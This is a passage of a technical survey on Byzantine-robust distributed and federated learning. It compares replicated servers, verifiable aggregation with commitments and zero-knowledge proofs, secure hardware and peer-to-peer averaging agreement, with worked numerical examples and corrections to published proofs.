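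*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) uses error feedback, in which a worker's later messages compensate for what compression removed from earlier ones. It adds two layers of momentum so that workers do not need large batches. The method reaches a point where the gradient's length is at most $\varepsilon$ within $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ steps, so halving $\varepsilon$ can take 16 times as many steps. The Byzantine workers limit how small $\varepsilon$ can be. *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method whose server does not need to know how many workers are Byzantine. Both methods rely on one honest server.

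Running such methods on six machines would not be enough to tolerate Byzantine servers. A Byzantine server that chooses the entries could repeatedly omit important ones, or ask different workers for different entries. The servers could prevent this by deriving the choice from a random seed shared by all servers and workers. Compressing models is harder than compressing gradients, because a gradient missing 99% of its entries can still update the rest of the model, while a model missing that many is useless. Servers could instead send compressed changes to their models. But ByzSGD's honest servers hold different models, so each worker would have to store a copy of every server's model, which would take 192 gigabytes for six servers and the eight-billion-parameter model.

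*Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) suggests another way to save traffic. Its design has no server, and machines screen their neighbours' models in compressed form before fetching the full ones. ByzSGD's workers could similarly request short summaries from all the servers and then fetch one full model. They would have to check that the model matches its summary, since a Byzantine server could send an honest summary and a false model. *Garfield*, by contrast, sends every vector in full.

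### Large models trained over the internet

Projects that train language models with volunteers combine both ways of reducing communication. In SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), each participant trains locally and then shares a heavily compressed pseudo-gradient, the total change in its model since the last exchange. With an eight-billion-parameter model, sending an update and downloading everyone else's took 12 seconds on average, at no more than 500 megabits per second. The whole exchange therefore moved at most 750 megabytes, less than a fortieth of the size of one uncompressed gradient.

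Each of these participants puts its update in its own online storage, and the others download it from there, so they do not depend on a parameter server to combine their updates. Cloudflare provided all the storage, so the machines could still fail together. A participant might also equivocate by replacing its file after some of the others had downloaded it.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced Gauntlet, a system that protects against bad updates by evaluating participants' updates and paying for good ones. Gauntlet was first used to help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) used it with SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters, which was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

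This is good evidence that compression and rare exchanges work at a scale far beyond ByzSGD's experiments. However, payment protects training differently from a robust aggregation rule. It discourages cheating by participants who want the money, but a saboteur may not care about losing it. Anyone can join these runs, so one attacker might also use many identities. ByzSGD assumes this can't happen, and without that assumption nobody can fix $f_w$ in advance.

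*Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day public run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 volunteers' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. The system splits the model so that no participant holds all of it, so it doesn't need to send whole models to everyone. ByzSGD's median compares complete copies of the same parameters, so it cannot be applied directly to such a system. Although anyone could contribute, the run still used a small set of central machines operated by the organisers.

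## Federated learning with several untrusted servers

Federated learning makes replicated servers harder to use. One worker's private data may be very different from another's, and many local training steps pull each worker's model towards fitting its own data. The workers, which researchers usually call clients, also join and leave between rounds.

Workers in federated learning often have slow uplinks. Suppose a model takes up 10 megabytes, and a worker can download at 100 megabits per second but upload at only 10. One upload takes 8 seconds, so sending the model to ten servers takes 80 seconds, while downloading ten models takes only 8. GuanYu and ByzSGD require many of these slow uploads because every worker sends its gradient to every server.

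### One upload, many downloads

*Fed-MS* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) keeps several servers but lets each worker upload only once. Its servers sit at the edge of the network, close to the workers and often outdoors, where attackers can reach them more easily than in a data centre. Each round has four steps:

1. Every worker takes $E$ training steps on its own data.
2. It uploads the resulting model to one server, chosen uniformly at random.
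3. Each server averages the models it received and sends the average to every worker.
4. Each worker combines the servers' models with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, dropping the $f_{ps}$ largest and $f_{ps}$ smallest values of each parameter.

The protocol requires a synchronous network, a majority of honest servers, and workers that are given $f_{ps}$. With ten servers, two of them Byzantine, a worker averages the middle six values of each parameter.

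GuanYu replicated the server five years before Fed-MS, and *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* credits that line of work with making the central entity Byzantine-tolerant. Qi and colleagues still call Fed-MS the first work on federated learning with Byzantine servers. The new elements in Fed-MS are the local training steps and the single upload.

Qi and colleagues also write that Fed-MS has the same communication overhead for aggregation as a single server, but this is true only of uploads. With 50 workers and ten servers, a round of Fed-MS takes 50 uploads and 500 downloads, compared with 50 of each for one server. Synchronous ByzSGD would normally also send 550 messages, but 500 would be uploads and 50 would be downloads. On the connection described above, a worker's transfers take 16 seconds in Fed-MS and 81 seconds with ByzSGD's pattern.

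### What a server misses when each worker uploads once

Suppose twelve workers finish a round with the values 1 to 12 for some parameter, which average 6.5. One of the four servers, D, is Byzantine. If every worker uploaded to every server, the three honest servers would all compute 6.5. A worker that dropped the highest and lowest of the four servers' values would be left with 6.5, whatever D sent.

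Now let each worker upload to one server. A receives 2, 3 and 7, B receives 1, 8 and 9, and C receives 6, 10 and 11. Their averages are 4, 6 and 9. The other three values go to D, which should report 7.

| D sends | Values a worker keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (the honest average) | 6 and 7 | 6.5 |
| −1,000 | 4 and 6 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 6 and 9 | 7.5 |

The single upload saves 36 of 48 messages, but it lets D move the result anywhere between 5 and 7.5. D can also send different values to different workers, so that some start the next round at 5 and others at 7.5.

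A designer could choose something in between. The next table is for 50 workers and ten servers, with all measurements in units of $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the workers' values for one parameter. The last column applies if the honest averages follow a bell curve and two Byzantine servers always send extremely low values.

| Uploads per worker | Workers heard by each server | Typical error of an honest server's average | Average shift by two Byzantine servers |
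|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A shift of 0.17 is modest, but the attacker can choose its direction separately for every parameter and repeat it every round. The shift also grows with $\sigma$, which is larger when workers' data differ.

Random choice sometimes leaves a server with no uploads. With all 50 workers online, at least one of eight honest servers receives nothing in about 4% of rounds. If only ten workers are online, any given server has a 35% chance of receiving nothing. The published algorithm divides by the number of uploads and has no rule for when that number is zero.

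Compression might make full uploading practical. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) shrank workers' updates tenfold and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. At that ratio, ten uploads take as much data as one uncompressed upload. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) builds on a method that sends only one bit per parameter, so ten uploads would take less than a third of the data in one full-precision message. But these methods compress changes to a model, so each server would have to know which model a worker started from.

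### The convergence proof

Qi and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds. They assume each worker's loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl and has a single minimum. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so the theorem does not cover the network in their experiments.

The bound contains a constant, $\Delta$, that adds up the sources of error. Two of its terms come from the use of several servers:

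$$\underbrace{\frac{4n_{ps}}{(n_{ps}-2f_{ps})^2}\,E^2G^2}_{\text{Byzantine servers}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{n_w-n_{ps}}{n_w-1}\cdot\frac{4}{n_{ps}}\,E^2G^2}_{\text{one upload per worker}}$$

Here $G$ is an upper bound on the size of a gradient. Both terms contain mistakes. If there is only one server, it receives every worker's upload, so the uploading term should be zero, but the formula gives $4E^2G^2$. The proof applies a result about sampling a group of workers, but uses the number of servers in place of the group size, $n_w/n_{ps}$. With the correct group size, the term becomes $\frac{4(n_{ps}-1)}{n_w-1}E^2G^2$. This grows with the number of servers, as the example with twelve workers suggests it should.

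The Byzantine term wrongly implies that attackers who control a fixed share of the servers lose their influence as the number of servers grows. Suppose 20 of 100 servers always send extremely low values. Trimming removes those 20 and the 20 highest honest values, which leaves the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the average of those 60 is about 0.42 standard deviations too low, and adding more servers in the same proportion does not reduce this bias. The squared error is at least 0.18 times the variance, but the bound in the proof is only 0.028 times the variance. Removing the square from the denominator gives a valid bound.

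These corrections do not change the $1/T$ rate. With 50 workers and ten servers, two of them Byzantine, one term rises from $1.1E^2G^2$ to $6.7E^2G^2$ and the other from $0.33E^2G^2$ to $0.73E^2G^2$. $\Delta$ already contains another term of $8E^2G^2$.

A more serious gap in Qi and colleagues' proof concerns equivocation, where a Byzantine server sends different models to different workers. They allow this behavior, but their proof bounds the distance between workers' models as if all workers started the round from the same model. The proof therefore covers only Byzantine servers that send every worker the same false model.

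It can probably be repaired. ByzSGD's servers keep their own models, so differences between the models can accumulate. Fed-MS's servers rebuild their models from the workers' uploads every round, and averaging several uploads cancels much of the difference between workers. If each of the ten servers receives uploads from exactly five workers, averaging and trimming together leave at most 31% of the squared spread, even under equivocation.

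### Tests with Byzantine servers

The experiments used 50 workers and ten servers to train MobileNet V2, a small image classifier designed for phones, on CIFAR-10. Training lasted 60 epochs, or 20 rounds of three local epochs according to the settings. Two servers were Byzantine and attacked in one of four ways:

- **Noise:** they added random noise to the true average.
- **Random:** they replaced every parameter with a random number between −10 and 10.
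- **Safeguard:** they subtracted 0.6 times the latest change in the model.
- **Backward:** they sent the average from two rounds earlier.

Fed-MS reached 73–76% accuracy under all four attacks, compared with 75% without an attack. In a separate test of the noise attack, Qi and colleagues raised the share of Byzantine servers from 10% to 30%. The final accuracy of ordinary federated averaging fell from 48% to 25%, while that of Fed-MS hardly changed.

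They also tried trimming only one value from each end when two servers were Byzantine, and accuracy stayed below 20% under the random and safeguard attacks. Workers therefore need a reliable upper limit on the number of Byzantine servers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) studies the choice of the corresponding limit for Byzantine workers.

The safeguard result does not fit the published formula. Subtracting 0.6 times the latest change gives a model 40% of the way from the old average to the new one. If two of ten servers send such models, plain averaging should make about 12% less progress per round, which cannot explain an accuracy below 20%. The code probably implemented a stronger attack than the paper describes.

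None of the four attacks, as described, sends different models to different workers or searches for the most harmful values within the honest servers' range. The experiments therefore did not test the extra freedom that sparse uploading gives an attacker.

### Fed-MS does not tolerate Byzantine workers

Qi and colleagues assume that every worker is honest and leave Byzantine workers for future work. An honest server averages about five uploads, so one Byzantine worker can move that average anywhere. The server then sends every worker a false model even though it followed the protocol. If two of ten servers are already Byzantine and workers trim two values from each end, one more false model is enough to defeat the trimming.

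A Byzantine worker could also ignore the rule and upload to all the servers. To prevent this, the servers could derive each worker's assignment from a shared random seed and reject other uploads.

Replacing the servers' averages with medians would help, but sparse uploading weakens this defence too. Suppose ten of 50 workers are Byzantine and each server receives uploads from exactly five workers. In about 36% of rounds, at least one of the eight honest servers would receive a Byzantine majority. If all the workers uploaded to every server, honest workers would outnumber Byzantine ones by four to one at each server.

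### When an honest update looks like an attack

Suppose seven hospitals train a model together, and one parameter matters only for children. Five treat adults and send 0 for that parameter, while the other two treat children and send 10. The average is 2.9, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the children's hospitals.

In another system, all the honest hospitals treat adults and two Byzantine workers send 10. The server receives the same seven numbers in both cases. If it ignores the two unusual values to prevent attackers from manipulating it, it also ignores the children. This ambiguity sets a lower limit on the error of any aggregation rule.

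*ByzFL* (2025), which presents a software library for testing robust federated learning, notes that even honest updates may diverge substantially when workers' data differ. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), attackers can exploit this divergence to make their updates hard to tell from honest ones. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) finds that defences that look for outliers penalise workers from minority groups.

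Separate servers add an element of chance. Suppose there are 15 honest workers and five honest servers, with three workers uploading to each. Three workers have unusual data and send 10, and the others send 0, so the true average is 2. The workers guard against one Byzantine server by dropping the highest and lowest of the five averages:

| Where the three unusual workers upload | Servers' averages | Trimmed mean |
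|---|---|---|
| Three different servers | 0, 0, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Two to one server, one to another | 0, 0, 0, 3.3, 6.7 | 1.1 |
| All to the same server | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 |

In the last case, an honest server looks exactly like a Byzantine one, so the workers discard its model. Tests that the workers run, such as ByzSGD's Lipschitz and outliers filters, have a related weakness, because a worker with unusual data predicts the next model badly.

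Qi and colleagues measured the effect of splitting data unevenly among workers while two Byzantine servers added noise. With the most uneven split, Fed-MS reached about 70% accuracy, 8 points less than when the workers' data were nearly identical. Ordinary averaging also lost about 10 points over the same range, so trimming may not have caused Fed-MS's loss. Runs without an attack at each level of unevenness would have separated the effect of trimming from that of uneven data.

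### Making the servers agree on the updates

Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastyc*, tolerate both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers. They considered letting workers combine different servers' models, but this would have required $3f_{ps}+1$ servers. Instead, they use a blockchain to make the servers agree on one set of updates, which reduces the requirement to $2f_{ps}+1$. A round works as follows:

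1. A random group of workers trains, and each member sends its signed update to every server.
2. Servers store the update and sign its hash. Signatures from $f_{ps}+1$ servers prove that at least one honest server checked and stored it.
3. A server with enough of these proofs writes a list of them to the blockchain. All the servers use the first valid list.
4. Each server combines the listed updates with a robust rule such as the median. The others sign its model if it is close enough to their own.
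5. Workers download one model that has $f_{ps}+1$ signatures.

The stored files survive as long as one storage machine is honest. The blockchain and the model owner, who starts the task, must both work correctly. The system therefore relies on other machines to keep the number of servers low. In the experiments, each computer ran a server, a storage machine and a member of the blockchain's voting group. If an attacker takes over whole computers, 16 of them tolerate five Byzantine ones, although the servers alone would tolerate seven.

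Boitier and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the selected workers are Byzantine, but a stricter limit applies if messages have no deadline. Suppose 20 of 50 selected workers are Byzantine. The servers can be sure of receiving only 30 updates, and a Byzantine server can propose a list of 30 updates that includes those from all 20 Byzantine workers, so the median would be taken over a list without an honest majority. The usual condition, $n_w\geq 3f_w+1$, allows at most 16 Byzantine workers out of 50.

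The accuracy tests used one server and 50 workers per round to recognise handwritten digits. Byzantine workers reversed their updates and made them five times as long:

| Byzantine workers out of 50 | Accuracy with averaging | Accuracy with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 96.3% |
| 20 | 10% | 94.7% |
| 30 | 10% | 10% |

With ten digits, 10% is no better than guessing. The runs with several servers measured only time and included no Byzantine server. Extrapolation to 500 rounds with a 12-megabyte model suggests that training would take 3.4 hours with one server, 5 hours with four and 13 hours with 16. Fantastyc also does not solve the problem of slow uplinks, since every worker still uploads to every server.

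### Passing the server's job around

Argyrou and colleagues have a different worker act as the server, or coordinator, in each round. Their system trains a fire detector on five cameras' data. The current coordinator keeps running totals of each worker's updates and permanently excludes a worker whose updates keep deviating from the rest. It then passes the model, these records and the name of the next coordinator to its successor.

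The threat model allows one Byzantine worker out of five, which stays the same throughout training and cannot see the others' gradients. Without an attack, accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of a fixed server's. When the attacker sent a small reversed update each round, the system excluded it after about six rounds, but it had already served as coordinator once. Argyrou and colleagues report that this did not reduce the final accuracy, but warn that a fixed server would never have given the attacker that role.

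All five attacks that Argyrou and colleagues tested changed only the update that the Byzantine worker submitted. A more dangerous attacker would submit honest updates and cheat only as coordinator. Nothing in its updates would justify excluding it, so it would become coordinator every fifth round. It could then replace the model or alter the records so that its successor excludes honest workers. Argyrou and colleagues leave verifiable aggregation to future work. Until a coordinator's work can be checked, rotation protects against a server that fails permanently but still requires trusting one machine in every round.

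### Hierarchies with servers at two levels

Hierarchical federated learning also uses many servers, but usually to spread the load. *SHFL* (2024) describes the standard three levels, in which devices train models, edge servers combine the models from their own devices, and a cloud server combines the edge servers' results. Unlike replicas, the edge servers do not duplicate each other's work, because each handles different devices.

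Many robust versions defend only against malicious workers. In *SHIELD*, the adversary controls a set of workers that send malicious updates up the hierarchy. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) also defends against malicious workers, and builds on an earlier method in which the server holds a trusted dataset.

*Blockchain-Assisted Privacy-Preserving and Robust Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two layers of blockchain to address poisoning by either workers or edge servers. *ByzTierFL* (2026) removes the central server, arranges the workers in tiers, and checks the models that pass between them.

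Robust aggregation at both levels of an ordinary hierarchy tolerates fewer Byzantine workers than a single median would. Suppose 100 workers form ten groups of ten, and both the edge servers and the cloud use medians. Five Byzantine workers can control the median of one group, and five such groups can control the cloud's median. An attacker who can choose where to place Byzantine workers needs only 25, compared with 50 against one median over all 100. Each Byzantine edge server reduces the number by five, so an attacker with two of them needs only 15 workers.

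A Byzantine edge server can also discard the updates of all ten workers in its group. If it serves the only region with a particular kind of data, the cloud receives no honest updates based on that data, and no aggregation rule in the cloud can recover them.

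## Checking one server's work instead of replicating it

Workers can also keep a single server and require proof that it did its computation correctly. The server then cannot alter the model unnoticed, and nobody has to find several independent operators. But a failed check does not produce a correct model, so training stops until the server is repaired or replaced.

### Checking a sum

The easiest job to check is adding up the workers' updates. The check uses a hash with the property that multiplying the hashes of several updates gives the hash of their sum. Raising 2 to the power of a number works this way. Suppose three hospitals hold the values 3, 4 and 2, and publish the hashes 8, 16 and 4. The product is 512, or $2^9$, so a server that reports a sum of 9 passes the check. A server that reports 10 fails, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Real systems do this arithmetic in a group where finding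 two vectors with the same hash is practically impossible.

VeriFL, a protocol for federated learning, relies on such a hash. Its original version published the hashes of the updates themselves, which can reveal an update that has few possible values. In the example, anyone who suspects that a hospital holds 3 can calculate $2^3$ and compare. Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, repaired this by hashing masked updates:

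1. Each worker commits to random seeds, which means that it can no longer change them but has not yet revealed them. It also gives the other workers encrypted shares of the seeds, in case it drops out.
2. It uses the seeds to mask its update, and sends the server the masked update and a signed hash of it.
3. The server returns the sum of the masked updates and all the hashes.
4. The workers sign what they received, which exposes a server that sent them different versions.
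5. They reveal the seeds, remove the masks from the sum and check it against the hashes.

The designer chooses how many workers, $t$, must take part for a round to finish. With ten workers and $t=7$, the protocol is secure even if the server colludes with three of them, because any two groups of seven share at least four workers. At least one of those four is honest and signs only one version. With $t=8$, the protocol would remain secure even if the server colluded with five workers, but training would stop if three workers went offline.

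The server can still leave out up to $N-t$ of the $N$ workers by pretending they are offline. With $t=7$, it could exclude the same three hospitals in every round, and the sum of the other seven updates would pass the check.

The protocol adds little traffic beyond the one full-size message that each worker still sends and the one it receives. But these messages use about 128 bits per parameter instead of the usual 32, which makes them four times as large unless the designer packs several parameters into one number.

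*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) also lets workers verify a sum without seeing each other's updates. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) does this with short tags whose size does not depend on the model, but it needs two servers that do not collude.

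### A correct average can still be a bad update

A proof that the server averaged the updates correctly does not protect against Byzantine workers. If one Byzantine worker lowers an average that should be 1 to −5, an honest server can still validly prove that −5 is the correct average, even though the update is harmful. Guo states explicitly that the repaired protocol does not prevent corrupt workers from poisoning the model through their own inputs.

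To protect against both kinds of attack, the server has to run a robust aggregation rule and prove that it ran that rule.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of aggregation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, use one to prove a sum:

1. Each worker publishes a signed commitment $g^w h^s$ to every parameter $w$ of its update, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $s$ is a random number. The random number prevents anyone from guessing $w$, as they could with VeriFL's original hashes.
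2. The worker sends the server its update and the random numbers.
3. The server adds up the updates and proves that they match the signed commitments and that the sum is correct.
4. The workers check the proof and stop training if it fails.

The server sees every update, so this design protects the model but not the workers' privacy.

It is also slow. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, generating one proof took about 55 minutes and checking it took about half as long. At that rate, a run as long as ByzSGD's 1,400 steps would need 53 days just to generate the proofs. The workers' commitments add more time, and took 10 to 20 minutes per worker for the smaller ResNet-18.

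Wang and colleagues estimate that each worker sends about three times as much data as usual, or 1.47 gigabytes for ResNet-50. Their estimate doesn't include the other workers' commitments, which a worker needs to check the proof. With 32 workers, the most they tested, these would add about 30 gigabytes per round.

A plain sum does not need a proof that takes so much computation. The commitments multiply like VeriFL's hashes, so the server could publish the sum of the updates and the sum of the random numbers, and each worker could check both against the product of the commitments. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful if outsiders have to check the result without seeing the model, or if the server uses a more complicated rule.

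### Why robust rules are harder to prove

Commitments can be added without being opened, but they cannot be compared this way. To prove that one hidden number is larger than another, the server typically breaks their difference into binary digits and proves that each digit is 0 or 1.

With 100 workers and a million parameters, the median needs about 100 million such comparisons, because the server has to show for each parameter that half of the values lie on either side of the result. Krum needs far fewer because it compares whole vectors, but it has to calculate the distances between 4,950 pairs of updates, which takes about five billion multiplications. For MDA, the server would also have to prove that no other group of updates has a smaller diameter.

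### A robust rule with a proof

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, designed a rule that is easier to prove. Each worker scales its update to length 1 and publishes signed commitments to the scaled update and its original length. The server adds the scaled updates to get a reference vector $r$, and calculates each update's cosine similarity to it:

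$$\cos(r,w_i)=\frac{\langle r,w_i\rangle}{\|r\|\,\|w_i\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The server discards updates whose similarity is below a threshold, restores the others to their original lengths and averages them. It needs one similarity test per worker to choose which updates to keep, and the proof avoids division and square roots by comparing squares. The proof does not reveal which updates the server rejected, or how many.

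The workers publish their commitments on an append-only board, such as a blockchain. Anyone who checks the proof takes the list of inputs from the board, so the proof fails if the server leaves out a worker that published before the deadline. The board also prevents the server from proving different results to different workers. But the board must be reliable, so the design still depends on something other than the single server. The board must also hold a lot of data, since 100 workers that each publish a commitment of about 32 bytes for each of a million parameters would add 3.2 gigabytes per round.

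Lesaignoux and colleagues estimate the following times for one round:

| Workers | Parameters | Generating the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 100 | 1 million | 147 s | 86 s |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,803 s | 842 s |

If checking time keeps growing in proportion to model size, 100 workers with an eight-billion-parameter model would need about eight days to check one round.

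In tests with six attacks, three datasets and up to 40% malicious workers, the rule lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1. An earlier rule by some of the same researchers, which is too complex to prove efficiently, lost 1.8.

The rule has two weaknesses that these attacks did not exploit. The first is that cosine similarity ignores length. If one of 100 workers sends an update in the right direction but 10,000 times as long as the others, it passes the test and makes the average about 100 times too long. Requiring a proof that each update's length is within a limit would prevent this and take little computation.

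The other weakness is that attackers help to determine the reference vector. Suppose six honest workers send noisy updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.25 between any two, and four Byzantine workers all send the same vector, at right angles to every honest update. The honest updates then have a similarity of 0.41 to the reference, and the malicious ones 0.74. The paper describes using the average similarity as the threshold, but does not test this option for accuracy. With that threshold, the server would reject every honest update and keep every malicious one, and could still prove that it followed the rule.

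*ByzSFL* (2025) instead has each worker calculate the weight of its own update and prove that it did so correctly. The weight depends on a reference gradient from validation data that a server distributes, so the workers have to trust that server's choice of data.

### Two servers that keep updates private

Some cryptographic designs use two servers, but mainly to hide the updates. In *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023), each worker splits its update into two random-looking shares, one for each server. One worker might split 5 into 12 and −7, and another might split 3 into −4 and 7. The first server's shares add up to 8 and the second's to 0, so the servers get the total, 8, without either one learning the workers' values.

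If the second server reports 100 instead of 0, the total becomes 108, and ELSA does not guarantee that anyone will notice. With one malicious server, ELSA guarantees only privacy, and both the sum and the check on update lengths can be wrong. Protecting privacy against a malicious server rather than a merely curious one adds 7–25% to the running time. As *ScionFL* (2022) points out, ELSA also does not support the median, trimmed mean or Krum, because it checks each update separately.

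Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, support Krum and the trimmed mean with two or more servers, at least one of them honest. The servers calculate on encrypted updates, and an honest server stops the protocol if another server's result does not match the workers' commitments. With 200 workers and 100,000 parameters, the traffic depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Traffic |
|---|---|
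| Limit on the length of updates | 0.005 GB |
| FLTrust (similarity to a trusted update) | 0.5 GB |
| Trimmed mean | 5.9 GB |
| Krum | 26.2 GB |

The updates would take only 0.08 gigabytes without encryption. Krum's figure may even be too low, because its traffic should roughly quadruple when the number of workers doubles. It did so between 50 and 100 workers, but only doubled between 100 and 200.

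The published protocol also has a privacy flaw similar to the original VeriFL's. Each worker publishes $g^u$ for every parameter $u$, without a random number to hide $u$. A parameter rounded to 24 bits has only about 17 million possible values, so an attacker can recover the parameter by trying them all.

All of PRoVeFL's servers have to cooperate to decrypt a result, so any one of them can halt training. Adding servers makes a privacy breach less likely but a shutdown more likely.

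### Running the server in secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Private Computation Space* (2026), which describes a federated learning system for agriculture, runs aggregation in one. The hardware measures the virtual machine, its boot settings and the aggregation program, and signs the result, which workers can compare with the hash of the published program before they send their updates. This process is called remote attestation.

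The program can use any aggregation rule, including the median or MDA, because the hardware runs the rule as ordinary code and does not have to prove each calculation. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), workers also have less to do than in cryptographic designs that split the computation between several parties. The main slowdown occurs when the updates do not fit into protected memory. *Voltran* (2024) explains that the processor then has to encrypt data as it moves them out.

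Workers have to trust the manufacturer, the hardware and the published program. The operator can still switch off the machine, block messages or restart the program from an old saved state. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes how such a rollback can replay an old model or bias the choice of workers. Suppose ten of 50 workers are Byzantine and the program picks ten of the 50 at random. A fair draw has a 1.8% chance of including five or more Byzantine workers, so an operator who keeps restarting the program would need about 55 attempts on average to get such a draw. To prevent this, *DIST-FL* uses several attested servers that record each selection and each model in a shared ledger, so it still relies on replication.

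Guo, Vaswani and colleagues (2024), in *ExclaveFL*, note that attackers have also extracted secrets from secure hardware through side channels, such as how long an operation takes. Their system therefore relies on the hardware only to run the right program, not to keep secrets. It signs a record of each training step, which an auditor can check.

### A group of hospitals with no common operator

Suppose 100 hospitals train a model with a million parameters, and no hospital trusts another to run the server alone. They could have five hospitals each run a ByzSGD server, have one hospital run a server that proves its work is correct, or put a single server in secure hardware.

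| Event | Five ByzSGD servers | One server with a proof | One server in secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator tries to send a false model | training continues | hospitals reject the model and stop | attestation prevents it if the hardware is secure and cannot be rolled back |
| One operator shuts down its server | training continues | training stops | training stops |
| Two operators collude | they can corrupt the model unnoticed | a false model still fails the check | protection still depends on the hardware |
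| An operator wants to read the updates | it can | it can | the hardware prevents it unless it leaks |

Replication keeps training going, but only while at most one of the five servers is Byzantine. A hospital that checks a proof never accepts a wrong result, even if no server is honest, provided that the cryptography and the board are sound.

Checking one server's work takes longer than replicating it. Suppose each hospital can upload at 10 megabits per second and download at 100, while the servers have faster connections. Sending an update to five servers and downloading five models takes about 18 seconds. With the proof by Lesaignoux and colleagues, uploading the update and its commitments takes about half a minute, downloading everyone else's commitments takes more than four minutes, and generating and checking the proof takes another four. The total of about nine minutes would matter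 little if the hospitals trained for several hours between rounds. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest medical imaging as a suitable use, because collecting the scans takes much longer than aggregation.

After detecting a fault, the hospitals still have to replace the server. They can all check a failed proof, but when messages stop, the operator can claim that a hospital is offline while the hospital claims that the operator is ignoring it, and the others cannot tell who is right. They therefore need a rule for changing operators that does not depend on settling the dispute.

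A different hospital could aggregate the updates in each round and be required to prove that it did so correctly. This would add the verifiable aggregation that Argyrou and colleagues' rotating coordinator lacks. If two of ten hospitals refused to cooperate, the group would lose two rounds in ten but would not have to accept a false model. The hospitals would still need a deadline for deciding when a turn had failed, and an append-only board to agree on which model is the latest.

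## When every machine is both server and worker

The hospitals could all do the server's job at every step instead of taking turns. Each machine would hold its own copy of the model, compute gradients on its own data, combine them with the other machines' gradients and update its copy. Researchers call a machine with both roles a peer or a node.

Merging the roles reduces GuanYu's three exchanges per step to two. Each peer can compute its gradient at the model it already holds, so servers don't have to send models to workers. The peers still exchange gradients and then updated models, but every machine sends to every other in both exchanges. With 24 peers, that takes 1,104 full-size messages per step, compared with 246 when GuanYu divides 24 machines into six servers and 18 workers.

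When every machine is both server and worker, a robust aggregation rule still limits the effect of bad gradients, and combining models still reduces drift. But a Byzantine peer can send both a bad gradient and a bad model, so a single limit $f$ replaces $f_w$ and $f_{ps}$. The i.i.d. assumption is also harder to defend, since peers such as hospitals often work together because their data differ. Larger batches cannot remove the resulting differences between honest gradients.

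### Averaging agreement

ByzSGD's five designers and a sixth colleague addressed these problems in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), which they presented at NeurIPS in 2021. They reduce training without a server to a simpler problem that they call averaging agreement.

Each honest peer $j$ starts with a vector $x^{(j)}$ and ends with a vector $y^{(j)}$. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the largest distance between two honest starting vectors and $\bar x$ their average, and define $\Delta(y)$ and $\bar y$ in the same way for the final vectors. A deterministic protocol achieves $C$-averaging agreement if, for any whole number $N$ that the designer chooses,

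$$\Delta(y) \leq \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\bar y-\bar x\| \leq C\,\Delta(x).$$

The final vectors must be close together, and their average must stay near the starting average. A smaller $C$ is better because it limits how far the average can move. Suppose three honest peers start with 0, 1 and 5, whose average is 2, and let $N=2$ and $C=0.5$. They must finish within 1.25 of each other, with an average between −0.5 and 4.5. Averaging agreement is weaker than approximate agreement, which would forbid −0.5 because it is below every honest starting value.

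### Why learning and averaging are equivalent

The goal is to minimise the average of the honest peers' losses. Let $K$ be the largest difference between two honest peers' true gradients at the same model, so $K$ measures how much their data differ. A training algorithm achieves $C$-collaborative learning if it brings the honest peers' models as close together as desired and reduces the norm of the average loss's gradient to at most about $CK$.

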